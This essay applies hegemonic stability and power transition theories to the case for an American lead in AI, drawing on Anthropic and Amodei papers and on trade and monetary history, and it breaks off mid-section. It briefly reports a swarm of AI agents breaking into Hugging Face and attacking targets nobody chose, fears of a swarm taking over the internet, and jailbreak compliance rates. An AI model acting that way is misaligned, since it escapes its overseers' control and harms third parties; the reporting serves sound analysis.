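# Hegemonic Stability and Power Transition Theories Applied to a US Lead in AI

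## What is claimed for an American lead in AI

Hegemonic stability theory and power transition theory try to explain how unequal power between states affects order and war. Political scientists and economists developed both in the second half of the twentieth century, with navies, currencies and industrial output in mind. Some AI companies, officials and analysts now make a similar argument about artificial intelligence, that the world will be safer and good choices will stay available for longer if the United States keeps well ahead of China. This argument is too new to have a track record, but the two theories have one because states have been far ahead of their rivals before.

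A *hegemon* is a state that is both strong enough and willing to set and enforce the main rules of relations among states. A country with the world's largest economy and army is not a hegemon if it declines to do this. Hegemonic stability theory is the view that an open and orderly international system needs one such state to supply and enforce it. The argument relies on the idea of a *public good*, a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one user does not use up for others. For example, when patrols keep sea lanes free of pirates, ships from countries that paid nothing for the patrols sail as safely as ships from the country that paid. Every small country would therefore rather let someone else pay, so the patrols happen only if one state gains enough from them to pay for them alone.

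Power transition theory holds that major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger nears or passes the dominant state in power. *Parity* means rough equality of power, and researchers in this tradition usually date it from when the challenger has 80 percent of the leader's power. There is no obvious way to convert that 80 percent into months of AI progress. A *dissatisfied state* wants to change the existing international rules and the benefits they assign. According to the theory, a satisfied state could overtake the leader peacefully.

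*Preventive war* is war that a state starts now to avoid facing a stronger rival later, for example by bombing a neighbor's half-built weapons plant. The term doesn't cover a first strike against an attack that looks imminent, such as bombing the neighbor's airfields while its planes are fueling.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

The fullest case for an American lead in AI is *2028* (2026), a policy paper that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in May. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a former US deputy national security adviser had made a shorter version of the case in *The Wall Street Journal* sixteen months earlier. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) told the incoming Trump administration that it had a chance to establish a historic advantage for the United States and "the free world."

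Anthropic's 2026 paper starts from the claim that the political system in which the most capable AI is first built will shape the rules for AI generally. It gives two main reasons to fear the Chinese Communist Party in that position. The first is that autocrats have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and powerful AI may remove that need. The second is that AI is also a military technology, one its owner can field in weeks. Anthropic's example is its own Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure.

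Developers need enormous numbers of advanced chips, or "compute," to train and run their models, and US export controls limit what China can buy. Anthropic put the American lead in model capability at several months or more. It said China had stayed close through smuggled chips, the use of data centers abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If Washington stopped all three, the company argues, the lead would reinforce itself, because more chips allow more experiments, experiments lead to better algorithms, and better models help to build their successors. Action in 2026 might then lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

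In the good scenario, American labs release a striking new model in 2028, and China has nothing like it until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the interval to settle rules and norms, and the American advantage is "a powerful deterrent to aggression." The lead also makes the United States a more attractive partner, which expands both the market for American AI and the coalition behind American norms. Talent keeps moving to the frontier, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. These effects reinforce one another over time. Beijing spends more on chips but otherwise accepts its lower position without resistance.

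In the bad scenario, Washington has not closed the leaks. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China adopts them faster across its economy and armed forces, and cheap Chinese systems running in Huawei and Alibaba data centers win customers, especially in poorer countries. The United States still has the better models in this scenario, but its lead is narrow, and Anthropic warns against such a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race."

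The mechanism behind that phrase differs from the one in power transition theory, although both place the danger near equality. Anthropic worries that a close race leads to carelessness, because companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. As evidence, the company notes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that in US government tests a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Those figures are a reason to worry about Chinese safeguards, but they don't show that American labs grow more careful as their lead grows, which the argument also requires.

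### Slowing down by as much as the lead

Four months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, which seems at first to conflict with the case for an American lead. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face and attacked other targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

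The essay also sets a limit on how much democracies can slow AI development without the agreement with China that Amodei hopes to see. According to the summary in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), they can slow only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks those projects would then take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

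If the lead is *L* months, China does not slow, and caution delays American labs by *s* months, then *L* − *s* months remain, and *s* may not exceed *L*. A lead of several months allows several months of safety work. A lead of 12 to 24 months would allow the year or two that Amodei wants, so the May paper and the September essay fit together, with the United States first building the lead and then using it. But months used for safety work no longer contribute to deterrence. If American labs use all 12 months of a 12-month lead on safety, no lead remains to deter anyone.

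Months may also be the wrong unit for measuring the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute. The United States could therefore slow its research, keep deploying AI at a far larger scale than China, and speed up again if it had to, which would make Amodei's ceiling too low. Parrack also points out that a rival could wipe out much or all of a lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. That would make the ceiling too high.

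Another assumption open to doubt is that China's pace is independent of America's. *America First* assumes that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether that country could slow down alone. If Chinese labs keep up largely by distilling American models, as Anthropic maintains, slower American progress gives them less to copy, and each month of caution shortens the lead by less than a month.

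### The government's version

The US government wants the lead too, and says so in stronger language. The White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American "global AI dominance" and describes a race with adversaries for supremacy. In the preamble to the administration's July 2025 action plan, quoted by Computer Weekly, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed the fear behind the policy in June 2026, when he said that America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). This view is not limited to Republicans. Lawfare quotes the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, warning that a country behind China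 on AI will be behind everywhere.

Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. But Amodei values an American lead partly because the US could give up some of it to develop AI more cautiously, while the administration wants to keep the lead and treats any slowing as a loss.

### Four claims inside the argument

The case for a lead is really several claims, and someone could accept one and reject the next.

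One claim is that a lead deters attack. This requires Beijing to see the lead, believe that it would matter in a war, and expect to do no better by acting early. Bauschard objects that an overwhelming American lead could instead give China a motive for preventive war. China might think its chance to act was running out and move against Taiwan or the American AI effort before the advantage became durable.

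A lead is also supposed to let the leader write the rules. This claim is the closest to hegemonic stability theory. The administration says on the web page for its *AI Action Plan* that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. McDonald and Burrows object in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that the ability to deploy AI at scale matters far more than having the most advanced model. Anthropic partly concedes this. It counts adoption at home and distribution abroad as separate fronts of the competition, and accepts that China could win on those while trailing on models.

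Another claimed benefit of an American lead is more time for safety work. A lead can take pressure off companies and governments, but someone still has to choose to use the extra time. When AI executives asked for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins," and described America's lead over China as something to preserve, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). A government that reasons this way will find a reason to hurry however large its lead is.

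The last claim, made by Anthropic, is that talks with Beijing on AI safety are most likely to be productive when the American lead is large. But *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering," in part because it fiercely opposes American containment of its economy. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, Qi (2026) quoted experts who saw no real difference between Amodei's position and that of the politicians who refuse to slow down, because in their view both aim to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony.

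This reaction covers only a few days when the American lead was modest, so it can't show what Beijing would do if it were two years behind. Leicht and Singer think the Chinese position may well change, but they expect the cause to be Chinese companies finding evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. That could happen with or without a large American lead.

### Whose options stay open

Proponents often defend the lead as a way of *keeping options open*, meaning that later choices remain available without unacceptable sacrifices. The phrase is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whose choices they are.

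A lead in AI may keep options open for the leading country. If the United States is two years ahead in 2028, it can decide then whether to slow down, what to share and with whom, and how hard to bargain. Anthropic's "breathing room" for democracies consists mostly of such options.

The options may instead belong to other states, which might want to choose their own suppliers, mix American and Chinese systems, or help write the rules. The argument for a lead can justify policies that reduce those options. Anthropic recommends "locking in" American infrastructure around the world now, so that Chinese firms lack footholds later. That may be good policy, but a country that has built its hospitals and ministries on one supplier's systems will find it expensive to switch.

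Or the options may be those of the world as a whole, meaning that humanity avoids irreversible outcomes such as losing control of AI systems, a permanent AI-run tyranny or a war between nuclear powers. Amodei appeals to a similar idea when he writes that society needs time to deliberate about how to use the technology. If American labs used their lead to work on safety, they could widen the world's options in this sense while leaving the United States with fewer. Everyone would have fewer options if the lead frightened China into war.

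### How big, and how fast

A lead has both a size and a rate of change. Suppose that at some point in 2028 the United States is 12 months ahead, meaning that China's best models match what American labs had a year before. In one scenario, the gap has been 12 months for a decade and everyone expects it to stay there. In another, it was 6 months a year earlier and will be 18 months a year later. A Chinese leader loses nothing by waiting in the first scenario, but in the second, each month of waiting leaves China in a worse position.

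Anthropic's target implies a good deal of change. If the lead was six months in mid-2026, it would reach 12 months by mid-2028 only if China covered 18 months' worth of American progress in those two years, and 24 months only if China covered six months' worth, a quarter of the American pace. In the good scenario, the lead is still growing at the start of 2028.

The theories differ over which feature of a lead matters. Hegemonic stability theory is mainly about its size, as are arguments that *preponderance*, a lead so large that no rival or coalition can match it, keeps the peace. Power transition theory is about how close the challenger is to the leader and whether it resents the rules. Explanations of preventive war focus on how fast the gap is changing, and in particular on a *commitment problem*: the side that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to use its strength, so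 a bargain that would suit both sides today fails. A 24-month American lead could therefore be dangerous while it is developing, even if it is stabilizing once established.

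## How a dominant state supplies order, and how often it has

Hegemonic stability theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939*, published in 1973, the economic historian Charles Kindleberger asked why the slump that started in 1929 spread so far and lasted so long. He answered that the world economy needed a country to stabilize it and had none. Britain had done the job until 1913 but no longer could, and the United States could but didn't want to. Eichengreen and DeLong quote his phrase "British inability and United States unwillingness" in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*.

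One of the tasks Kindleberger had in mind was keeping a market open for distress goods, which producers must sell at whatever price they can get. After the Wall Street crash, the prices of coffee, copper, rubber and other imported raw materials fell by 10 to 25 percent, as Kindleberger (1988) recounted in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, and the countries that exported them badly needed customers. Congress raised American tariffs instead, and more than forty countries retaliated.

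The stabilizer also had to keep lending abroad when business was bad, but American lending was unsteady. The stock market boom that began in 1928 drew American money home and left Germany, Australia and Argentina short of capital.

The most urgent task was to lend during a panic, so that a sound bank or government that had run out of cash could borrow against its assets instead of selling them in a falling market. Nobody lent enough in 1931. A large bank failed in Vienna, where German banks held deposits. London merchant banks had lent to the Germans, and the failure made investors begin to worry about other banks. The panic reached Berlin, then London and New York. The new Bank for International Settlements tried to organize loans for Austria but was too small. The Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to Central Europe, and Kindleberger thought that the United States and France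 did not yet recognize their international responsibilities.

A large lead over other countries can make a state able to do this job, but it doesn't make the state willing.

### When one state will pay alone

Suppose a public good is worth 100 to the world and costs 30 to supply. The world would be better off with it, but each government compares the cost with only its own share of the benefit. A state that receives a share *s* of the total benefit *B* will supply the good alone when *sB* is greater than the cost *C*, which here means when its share is above 30 percent.

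Suppose a good is worth 100 to all states together and costs 30 to supply. A state with a 40 percent share of the benefit gains 40, pays 30 and comes out 10 ahead, while the other states gain 60 and pay nothing. Kindleberger thought a leader normally bears a disproportionate part of the cost, because everyone else expects to enjoy the good anyway. A state with a 25 percent share would pay 30 to gain 25, so it won't supply the good. On this reasoning, the world loses the good when the largest state's share falls from 40 percent to 25, even though the good's value and cost haven't changed.

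Now suppose another state has a 20 percent share. Neither it nor the 25 percent state will pay 30 alone, but together they gain 45. Both are better off if the larger pays between 10 and 25 and the smaller pays the rest. If they pay 17 and 13, for example, they come out 8 and 7 ahead.

In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) objected that the theory assumes the goods in question are public and that states can't act together to supply them. If a few mid-sized states can act together, nobody needs a hegemon. Snidal's models also implied, more surprisingly, that a hegemon's decline can leave the world with a better and fairer outcome than it had at the hegemon's peak. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) thought that Snidal had argued badly for the claim that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but built a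 different model that supported it.

The two states in the example can strike a deal more easily because neither is tempted to free ride, since each knows the other wouldn't supply order alone. If a third state also had a 20 percent share, the temptation would return, because any two of the three could supply order together and each would prefer to be the one left out. Snidal's objection is therefore strongest when very few states matter.

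The assumption that the goods are public is also doubtful, at least for trade. A government can exclude countries that don't cooperate by cutting tariffs on one country's goods and keeping them high on another's. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, lists the public-goods assumption as one of three premises that critics had attacked. The other two were that a hegemon would want free trade and that only one very large state could supply it. Lending in a panic is a mixed case, because the lender chooses who gets the money, but a loan that stops the panic also makes countries that borrowed nothing safer.

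### Benevolent and coercive hegemons

Kindleberger's leader pays more than its share for the sake of the system. The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner, who also helped found the theory, argued instead that hegemons keep markets open because they profit from them, as Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) note in *Hegemonic Globalization*, and that they will use military and political power to keep them open.

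*State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (Krasner 1976) identifies three benefits a hegemon gets from open trade. Trade raises its income and, as long as its technological lead is increasing, its rate of growth. Trade also gives it leverage, because a very large economy depends on foreign trade less than a small one does. If trade makes up a tenth of one country's economy and half of its neighbor's, both know that a break in trade would hurt the neighbor more, and the larger country can use that to get its way on other matters.

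On this view, the hegemon imposes much of the order it supplies. Britain forced India into the international economy and intervened often in Latin America to open markets there. After 1945 the United States used its economic leverage to make Britain give up imperial preference, the system of lower tariffs within the British Empire. Smaller states may still gain from this kind of order, but they are not guaranteed to.

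Two formal models suggest that coercion does not become more common as the hegemon gets larger. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, by the economist Barry Eichengreen (1987), models two countries that both benefit from fixed exchange rates. Either can cheat by devaluing its currency to win export markets at the other's expense. Cheating damages confidence in the system, and each country bears that damage in proportion to its size.

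Suppose devaluing gains a country 3 and does 10 of damage, which countries bear in proportion to their size. A country that makes up a fifth of the world economy bears only 2 of the damage, so it comes out 1 ahead by cheating. The large country that makes up the rest could devalue in response, but it would win back 3 and bear 8 of the further damage, so it has no reason to retaliate. Two countries of equal size would each bear 5, so neither would gain by cheating. In this simple version of the model, a world of equals is more stable, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

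The hegemon can instead pay the small country not to cheat. The small country gains only 1 by cheating, while the large one loses 11, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. Eichengreen concluded that the more dominant a country is, the more it will prefer rewards to punishments.

Broner and colleagues reached a similar result in a different way. In their model, countries disagree about policy, on anything from product standards to forms of government, and trade more easily with countries whose policies resemble their own. A hegemon is such an attractive trading partner that others move toward its policies, and each one that moves gives the rest a further reason to follow. The hegemon can also threaten to cut off trade with any country that doesn't conform. Only mid-sized hegemons use this threat, because too few countries would give in to a small hegemon to make it worthwhile,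 and a very large one draws others toward its policies without it.

In this model, average welfare rises when all countries adopt the hegemon's policies, but the countries whose preferences are furthest from the hegemon's do worst. They may still conform because all the other countries already have.

In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) asked why states would want cooperation, whereas previous writers had asked who would supply it. In this literature, a regime is a set of agreed rules and procedures for one area, such as trade or money. It helps governments learn what others are doing, makes cheating easier to spot, and saves them from negotiating every bargain from scratch. These benefits remain when the largest member declines. In his 1984 book *After Hegemony*, Keohane argued that a regime is much harder to create than to keep, so institutions built under a hegemon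 may survive its decline. Kindleberger hoped in 1988 that they would, but did not go so far as to predict it.

### The record in trade

Krasner ran the best-known early test, comparing the openness of world trade with the leading state's position in income per head, total output, world trade and foreign investment. He measured openness by tariff levels, the ratio of trade to national income, and how far trade was confined to regional blocs.

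| Period | Leading state | World trade | As the theory predicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opening | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, slipping | Closing modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, slipping further | Opening | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States, ahead | Closing | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | Opening | Yes |
| 1960 to mid-1970s | United States, slipping | Still opening | No |

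Half of the six periods fit the theory, and Krasner explained the others as cases where policy lagged behind changes in a state's power. Britain stayed committed to free trade long after its position had weakened, because free trade had enriched the bankers and exporters who wanted it to continue and ruined many of the farmers who might have opposed it. In the United States, a century of tariffs had produced industries that depended on them and congressional committees that found it easiest to settle disputes by raising everyone's protection. Krasner thought states change course only when an outside shock, usually a catastrophe, makes the old policy untenable.

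That is plausible history, but it weakens the theory. If a hegemon's policy can lag decades behind the rise or fall of its power, many sequences of events would fit the theory, and six periods are too few to test the amended version.

The periods that do fit the theory also fit it imperfectly. In 1880, Britain's share of world trade was more than twice that of France, the next largest, but the American economy was already bigger than Britain's. The United States kept its high tariffs throughout the century, and Britain could not get it to lower them through incentives or pressure. The free-trade order of the 1860s was mainly European.

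Krasner thought British power was partly responsible for the fall in European tariffs. In his account, Napoleon III signed the Anglo-French trade treaty of 1860 mainly to secure good relations with Britain, and the treaty led to a series of others. McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Nineteenth-Century Tariff Levels in Europe*, found little evidence that Britain had made other governments lower their tariffs. He gave more weight to the business cycle, since governments find it easier to cut duties in good times.

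Another difficulty is that "hegemon" is a yes-or-no label, and scholars disagree about which years it fits. In a 1992 article, the political scientist Edward Mansfield instead measured how concentrated power was among the major states. He found a U-shaped relationship, with more trade at high and low concentration than in between. Krasner similarly expected openness from a system with one dominant state or with many small, advanced states, and thought the worst case was a few very large states at different levels of development. A declining hegemon may have to pass through this middle range of concentration.

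The largest body of evidence comes from Broner and colleagues, who collected 77,000 treaties signed between 1800 and 2020 and used them to measure how closely countries' policies match. Powerful states sign far more treaties than others. Countries that sign more treaties with each other trade more afterward, even after controlling for tariffs and trade agreements. Two countries that have each signed many treaties with the same hegemon also trade more with each other than expected from the treaties between them. These findings fit the idea that hegemons draw countries together, but they are weaker evidence that hegemons are necessary, since a powerful state has more partners and more business to settle and so would sign more treaties whatever its effect on the system.

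Their data also show treaty-making moving toward rising powers. In South America it moved from Britain to the United States in the late nineteenth century, and in much of the world it has moved from the United States to China in recent decades. The total number of new treaties has fallen since the early 2000s, by a proportion similar to the drops during the two world wars.

### The record in money

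The theory should fit international finance best, where Kindleberger first applied it. Eichengreen examined three monetary systems and asked whether a dominant state designed each one, ran it and rescued it in emergencies.

Before 1914 most major currencies were convertible into gold at a fixed rate, and London was the center of the system. When the Bank of England raised its interest rate, money flowed to London from everywhere. Other European central banks raised their own rates in response and made up their losses by drawing money from poorer countries, which could not resist. A group of rich European countries therefore enjoyed most of the stability that Britain is supposed to have supplied, partly at the expense of everyone else. Britain also did little emergency lending. In the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907, when the money available to lend was in Paris, the Bank of England was more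 likely to need a loan than to make one.

The period between the wars is the best evidence for Kindleberger, but Eichengreen found problems there too. France and the United States piled up gold until they held nearly 63 percent of the world's central bank reserves at the end of 1932. Central banks competed for the rest by raising interest rates, which helped nobody and deepened the slump. A dominant central bank might have stopped this, but it is less clear that one could have stopped the panic of 1931. Britain borrowed $650 million in New York and Paris with little delay and still had to leave the gold standard that September. If investors had good reasons to doubt the pound, a larger loan would only have delayed Britain's exit.

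By Krasner's figures, the US share of world trade in 1928 was only 26 percent larger than Britain's, so the United States may have been less able to lead in the 1930s than Kindleberger supposed. Krasner left open whether that margin was enough to build an open system, but he had no doubt that American officials made little effort to build one.

In 1944 a conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, designed a system in which other currencies had fixed values against the dollar and foreign governments could exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. American power was at its peak, and the new International Monetary Fund looked much more like the American plan than the British one. Britain had wanted a fund of $26 billion and the United States one of $5 billion, and they settled on $8.8 billion. Eichengreen argues that even a hegemon had to compromise, since a bankrupt Britain still won the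 right for countries to devalue when they had to and to control movements of capital.

For the next decade or so, the United States behaved much as Kindleberger said a leader should. It gave Europe $11.6 billion through the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1952, and it accepted exports from Europe and Japan even when governments there discriminated against American goods. No other episode fits the benevolent version of the theory so well. At the time, the United States was economically far ahead of every rival, had just fought a world war, and feared the Soviet Union.

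It didn't last, because the world needed more dollars each year as trade grew, but American gold reserves did not keep pace. By 1965 foreign governments held more claims on the United States than its gold could cover. Supplying the world with dollars had gradually undermined the American promise to redeem them for gold. Eichengreen thought this was a general pattern, in which a hegemon that stabilizes the system tends to lose the capacity to keep doing so. The United States already needed help in the 1960s. A group of ten rich countries organized the rescues of that decade, and when speculators attacked the dollar in 1967 and 1968, other governments sold their own gold alongside the United States to defend it.

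President Nixon ended the exchange of dollars for gold in 1971. If order depended on American dominance, it should have decayed from then on. In some respects it did, as exchange rates have floated ever since, but governments didn't return to the trade wars of the 1930s. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* attributes this to the Group of Seven, the regular meetings of the leading industrial democracies, which acted as a "group hegemon" when no member could supply order alone. That would make the Group of Seven an example of Snidal's small group. But Kindleberger complained in 1988 that the summits produced little more than photographs. He gave more credit to the swap network, an arrangement dating from 1961 in which central banks lend each other their currencies, though he warned that it needs strong central banks to lead it.

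The United States supplied order in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The Federal Reserve lent dollars to other central banks through its swap lines and in effect became the world's emergency lender, as the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Charles Kindleberger, the dollar system and financial crises* describes. The United States had a much smaller share of world output by then than in 1945, but foreign banks had borrowed in dollars, and only the Fed could create them. The Fed chose 14 central banks to receive swap lines, and the others had to manage without them.

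Eichengreen and DeLong wrote in mid-2012 that Germany was in the position of the United States in 1931, able to stop the euro crisis but unwilling to accept the responsibility. Within weeks the president of the European Central Bank promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the currency, and the panic eased even though no state had become more dominant. The bank had decided that it had the authority to act, which is closer to what Keohane would have expected.

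Dominant states have sometimes supplied order, most clearly between 1945 and about 1960. They have also failed to supply it when they could have, and groups of states and institutions have supplied it in their place. Eichengreen added that a leader must be very far ahead of its rivals to act as an emergency lender, which Britain was not in the 1870s and the United States was not in the 1960s. All of this concerns economic order, not whether dominance also prevents war.

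### What an AI leader could supply

Measured by computing power, the American lead in AI is wide enough to count as dominance. The ninefold advantage that Parrack reports is larger than any ratio in Krasner's tables, where the highest figure is for 1950, when American foreign investment was about seven times that of the next country. Measured in months of model capability, the lead is much less imposing. The nearest equivalents in AI to an open market for distress goods, which the United States might supply, are safety standards, model testing, warnings about incidents, and access to the models themselves. These differ a good deal in how far they are public goods.

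Safety standards and testing methods are nearly pure public goods. Once somebody has published a reliable test of whether a model will help build a weapon, a lab in Hangzhou can use it as easily as one in San Francisco. Standards and tests are also cheap compared with the harm they might prevent, so states can supply them without a hegemon. If a testing method costs 2 percent of what it is worth to the world, any state that gets more than 2 percent of the benefit should be willing to pay for it alone. Britain, with about 3 percent of the world economy, opened the first government institute for this kind of work in 2023.

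Testing each new AI model takes skilled people, computing power and the developer's cooperation, and testers who are busy with one model can't examine another. A country that hosts the leading developers has an advantage in testing that other countries can't buy.

A warning about an incident takes little effort to share and can reach everyone at once, but whoever has the information can withhold it and may have good reason to. If an American lab finds that its model can break into widely used software, everyone who runs that software needs to know, but attackers could use the same information. The obvious course is to tell the software's makers first, then allies, and rivals late or never, so warnings of this kind would be public goods only within a select group.

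Access to the best models isn't a public good, because a company can cut off a customer or a whole country, and each use takes up computing power that somebody else could have had. Models whose weights anyone can download are an exception, because nobody can exclude later users or recall the copies. Chinese companies offer the strongest of these models, including Kimi K3, which comes close to the American leaders. So on the strict definition, China supplies more of this public good than the United States does. Whether the world benefits on balance is uncertain, since people who want to misuse these models can't be excluded either.

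For those who fear losing control of AI, the most important public good is restraint, meaning that developers don't build or release systems they can't control. Kindleberger's reasoning applies poorly to restraint. A single lender can stop a panic however little other lenders lend, but one careful country can't keep the world safe from dangerous AI if another is careless, so restraint by the leader alone may achieve very little. It would also shrink the leader's lead, as Amodei's ceiling on unilateral slowing implies.

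On restraint, the United States and China look more like the two states with 25 and 20 percent than like a hegemon and its followers. Neither can supply restraint alone, each would gain if both did, and there is no third state of similar size that they could rely on to supply it instead. The example assumed that each state could see whether the other had contributed, which would be hard to arrange between the United States and China.

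Supplying access also creates a problem for the supplier, similar to the trouble with the dollar. Krasner warned that openness helps a large country grow only while it keeps its technological edge, because competitors learn how to catch up through the open exchange of technology. Gilpin similarly argued that a hegemon's advanced techniques spread to less advanced societies, and power moves with them. If Chinese developers learn from American models by distillation, as Anthropic maintains, the United States would give away part of the lead that made its offer attractive if it offered its models to the whole world.

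### Whether Washington wants the job

Fang and Zhang (2025), two scholars at universities in Beijing, argue in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership* that a country ahead in technology leads only if it sets rules that other countries choose to accept. Usain Bolt was the fastest sprinter for a decade, but other runners did not regard him as a leader. Sebastian Coe, a former middle-distance champion, became a leader when he ran the sport's governing body. Fang and Zhang found that American policy documents from 2016 to 2025 combine ethical frameworks and international initiatives with measures to hold competitors back.

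American conduct in 2026 was also mixed. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for the Trump administration's first AI dialogue with China, in which Treasury Secretary Bessent would lead the American side. One analyst expected the two governments to agree on little more than basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The administration was also talking with American companies about voluntary safety standards for new models. These were small steps toward supplying something that other countries could use.

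The same report, from July, said that the administration had pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. If criminals or spies were misusing the models, shutting them off protected people everywhere, and Washington was supplying a public good at the expense of an American company. But foreign customers who had done nothing wrong also stood to lose the models, and they had no say in the decision. Krasner described this kind of power, in which a state can threaten to close the system because closure would hurt it less than it would hurt others. A foreign ministry choosing an AI supplier that summer could reasonably have concluded that it too could lose access without a say, even if the shutdown did protect the public.

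Washington was also considering restrictions on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Broner and colleagues would expect this sort of bloc-building from a medium-sized hegemon, which is strong enough for its threats to matter but still needs to make them.

President Trump's November remarks on AI regulation were also mixed. Early in the month Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation."

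A government can oppose regulation and still share warnings, fund testing methods or talk to its rivals, so these remarks don't settle whether the United States would supply other AI public goods. But they do make it harder for it to supply standards, because few countries will accept rules from a government that won't impose them on its own companies. The United States had a similar problem in the 1920s, when its diplomats called for an open door in world trade while Congress raised tariffs. Krasner considered this call a slogan rather than a policy.

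The comparison with the 1920s has limits. In Kindleberger's account, the United States did little until the mid-1930s, whereas the administration of 2026 was at least planning talks and discussing standards. But if the parallel holds at all, the timing should worry anyone who expects an American lead to produce American leadership. The United States had the world's strongest economy by 1919 but did not take up the role that Kindleberger wanted for it until after 1945, following a depression and a second world war. That delay of about 25 years is much longer than the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for in 2028.

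## Whether overwhelming power prevents war

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left the United States as the only great power, a condition that political scientists call *unipolarity*. Most expected it to be brief. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that it would last and be peaceful. If an overwhelming AI lead deters aggression, it presumably does so for the reasons he gave.

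### A gap too wide to close

Wohlforth argues that a state can become too strong for others to *balance* against, which means arming or forming alliances against it. If the strongest state has 40 units of power and four others have 15 each, any three of the four have 45 together, so an alliance against the leader is worth trying. If the leader has 60 and the others have 10 each, all four together have only 40, and whichever moves first must face the leader before the rest have joined. Wohlforth thought the United States was already so strong that balancing against it was impractical. He expected no state to match it in any of the main elements of power for many decades.

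If he was right, no other state can adopt a policy that depends on beating the United States in a war or a long rivalry, so no state fights over who leads the system. Weaker states do better by siding with the leader than by opposing it. They also have less reason to fear one another, because the United States has the means and the motive to ease their disputes. Once it takes a side, everyone can guess who will win.

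The last of these effects depends on what the United States does as well as how strong it is, so Wohlforth saw American withdrawal from international affairs as the main threat to the arrangement.

Ten years later, Wohlforth's *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* proposed that states, like people, want status for its own sake. When several states are about equally strong, they can disagree about which ranks higher, and each can feel that the others deny it the standing it deserves. There is much less to dispute when one state is far ahead. A return to several equal powers would therefore make war more likely, even among states with little material reason to fight. Wohlforth acknowledged that this argument is hard to test, because governments that want status usually want other things at the same time.

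### The balancing that did not come

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz called unipolarity the least durable arrangement. He argued that dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and that weaker states worry about what a dominant power will do later even if it behaves with restraint. European states had combined against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, and Waltz expected other states to balance against the United States in the same way, though he said he could not predict when from his theory.

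Layne had made a similar forecast in 1993, and in 2006 he admitted that it had been wrong. He and Waltz had overlooked that other major powers had reasons to align with Washington as well as to oppose it. They also did not foresee how much internal problems would hold back Russia, China, Germany and Japan, or see that it is harder to balance against a state that is already dominant than to stop one that is still rising. The last point weakens Waltz's historical examples, since Napoleon and Hitler were still trying to conquer Europe when the coalitions against them formed.

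Layne still thought the reasoning was sound and that China might yet prove it right. He believed China was trying to close the economic and technological gap first and putting off a military buildup that would alarm Washington. He took Beijing's slogan of a "peaceful rise" as strong evidence that Chinese leaders feared the United States would attack before China caught up. If Layne is right, Chinese spending on chips and AI is an early stage of balancing, and a wide American lead has encouraged it.

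### Weak states without a protector

This debate was mostly about how long American preponderance would last. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), asked how peaceful it was while it lasted. He agreed with Wohlforth that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one, but thought the sole great power would keep fighting weaker states.

Monteiro called other states major powers if they could deter an American attack and minor powers if they could not. The major powers include every other nuclear-armed state. Japan and the tiny Pacific island of Niue are both minor powers.

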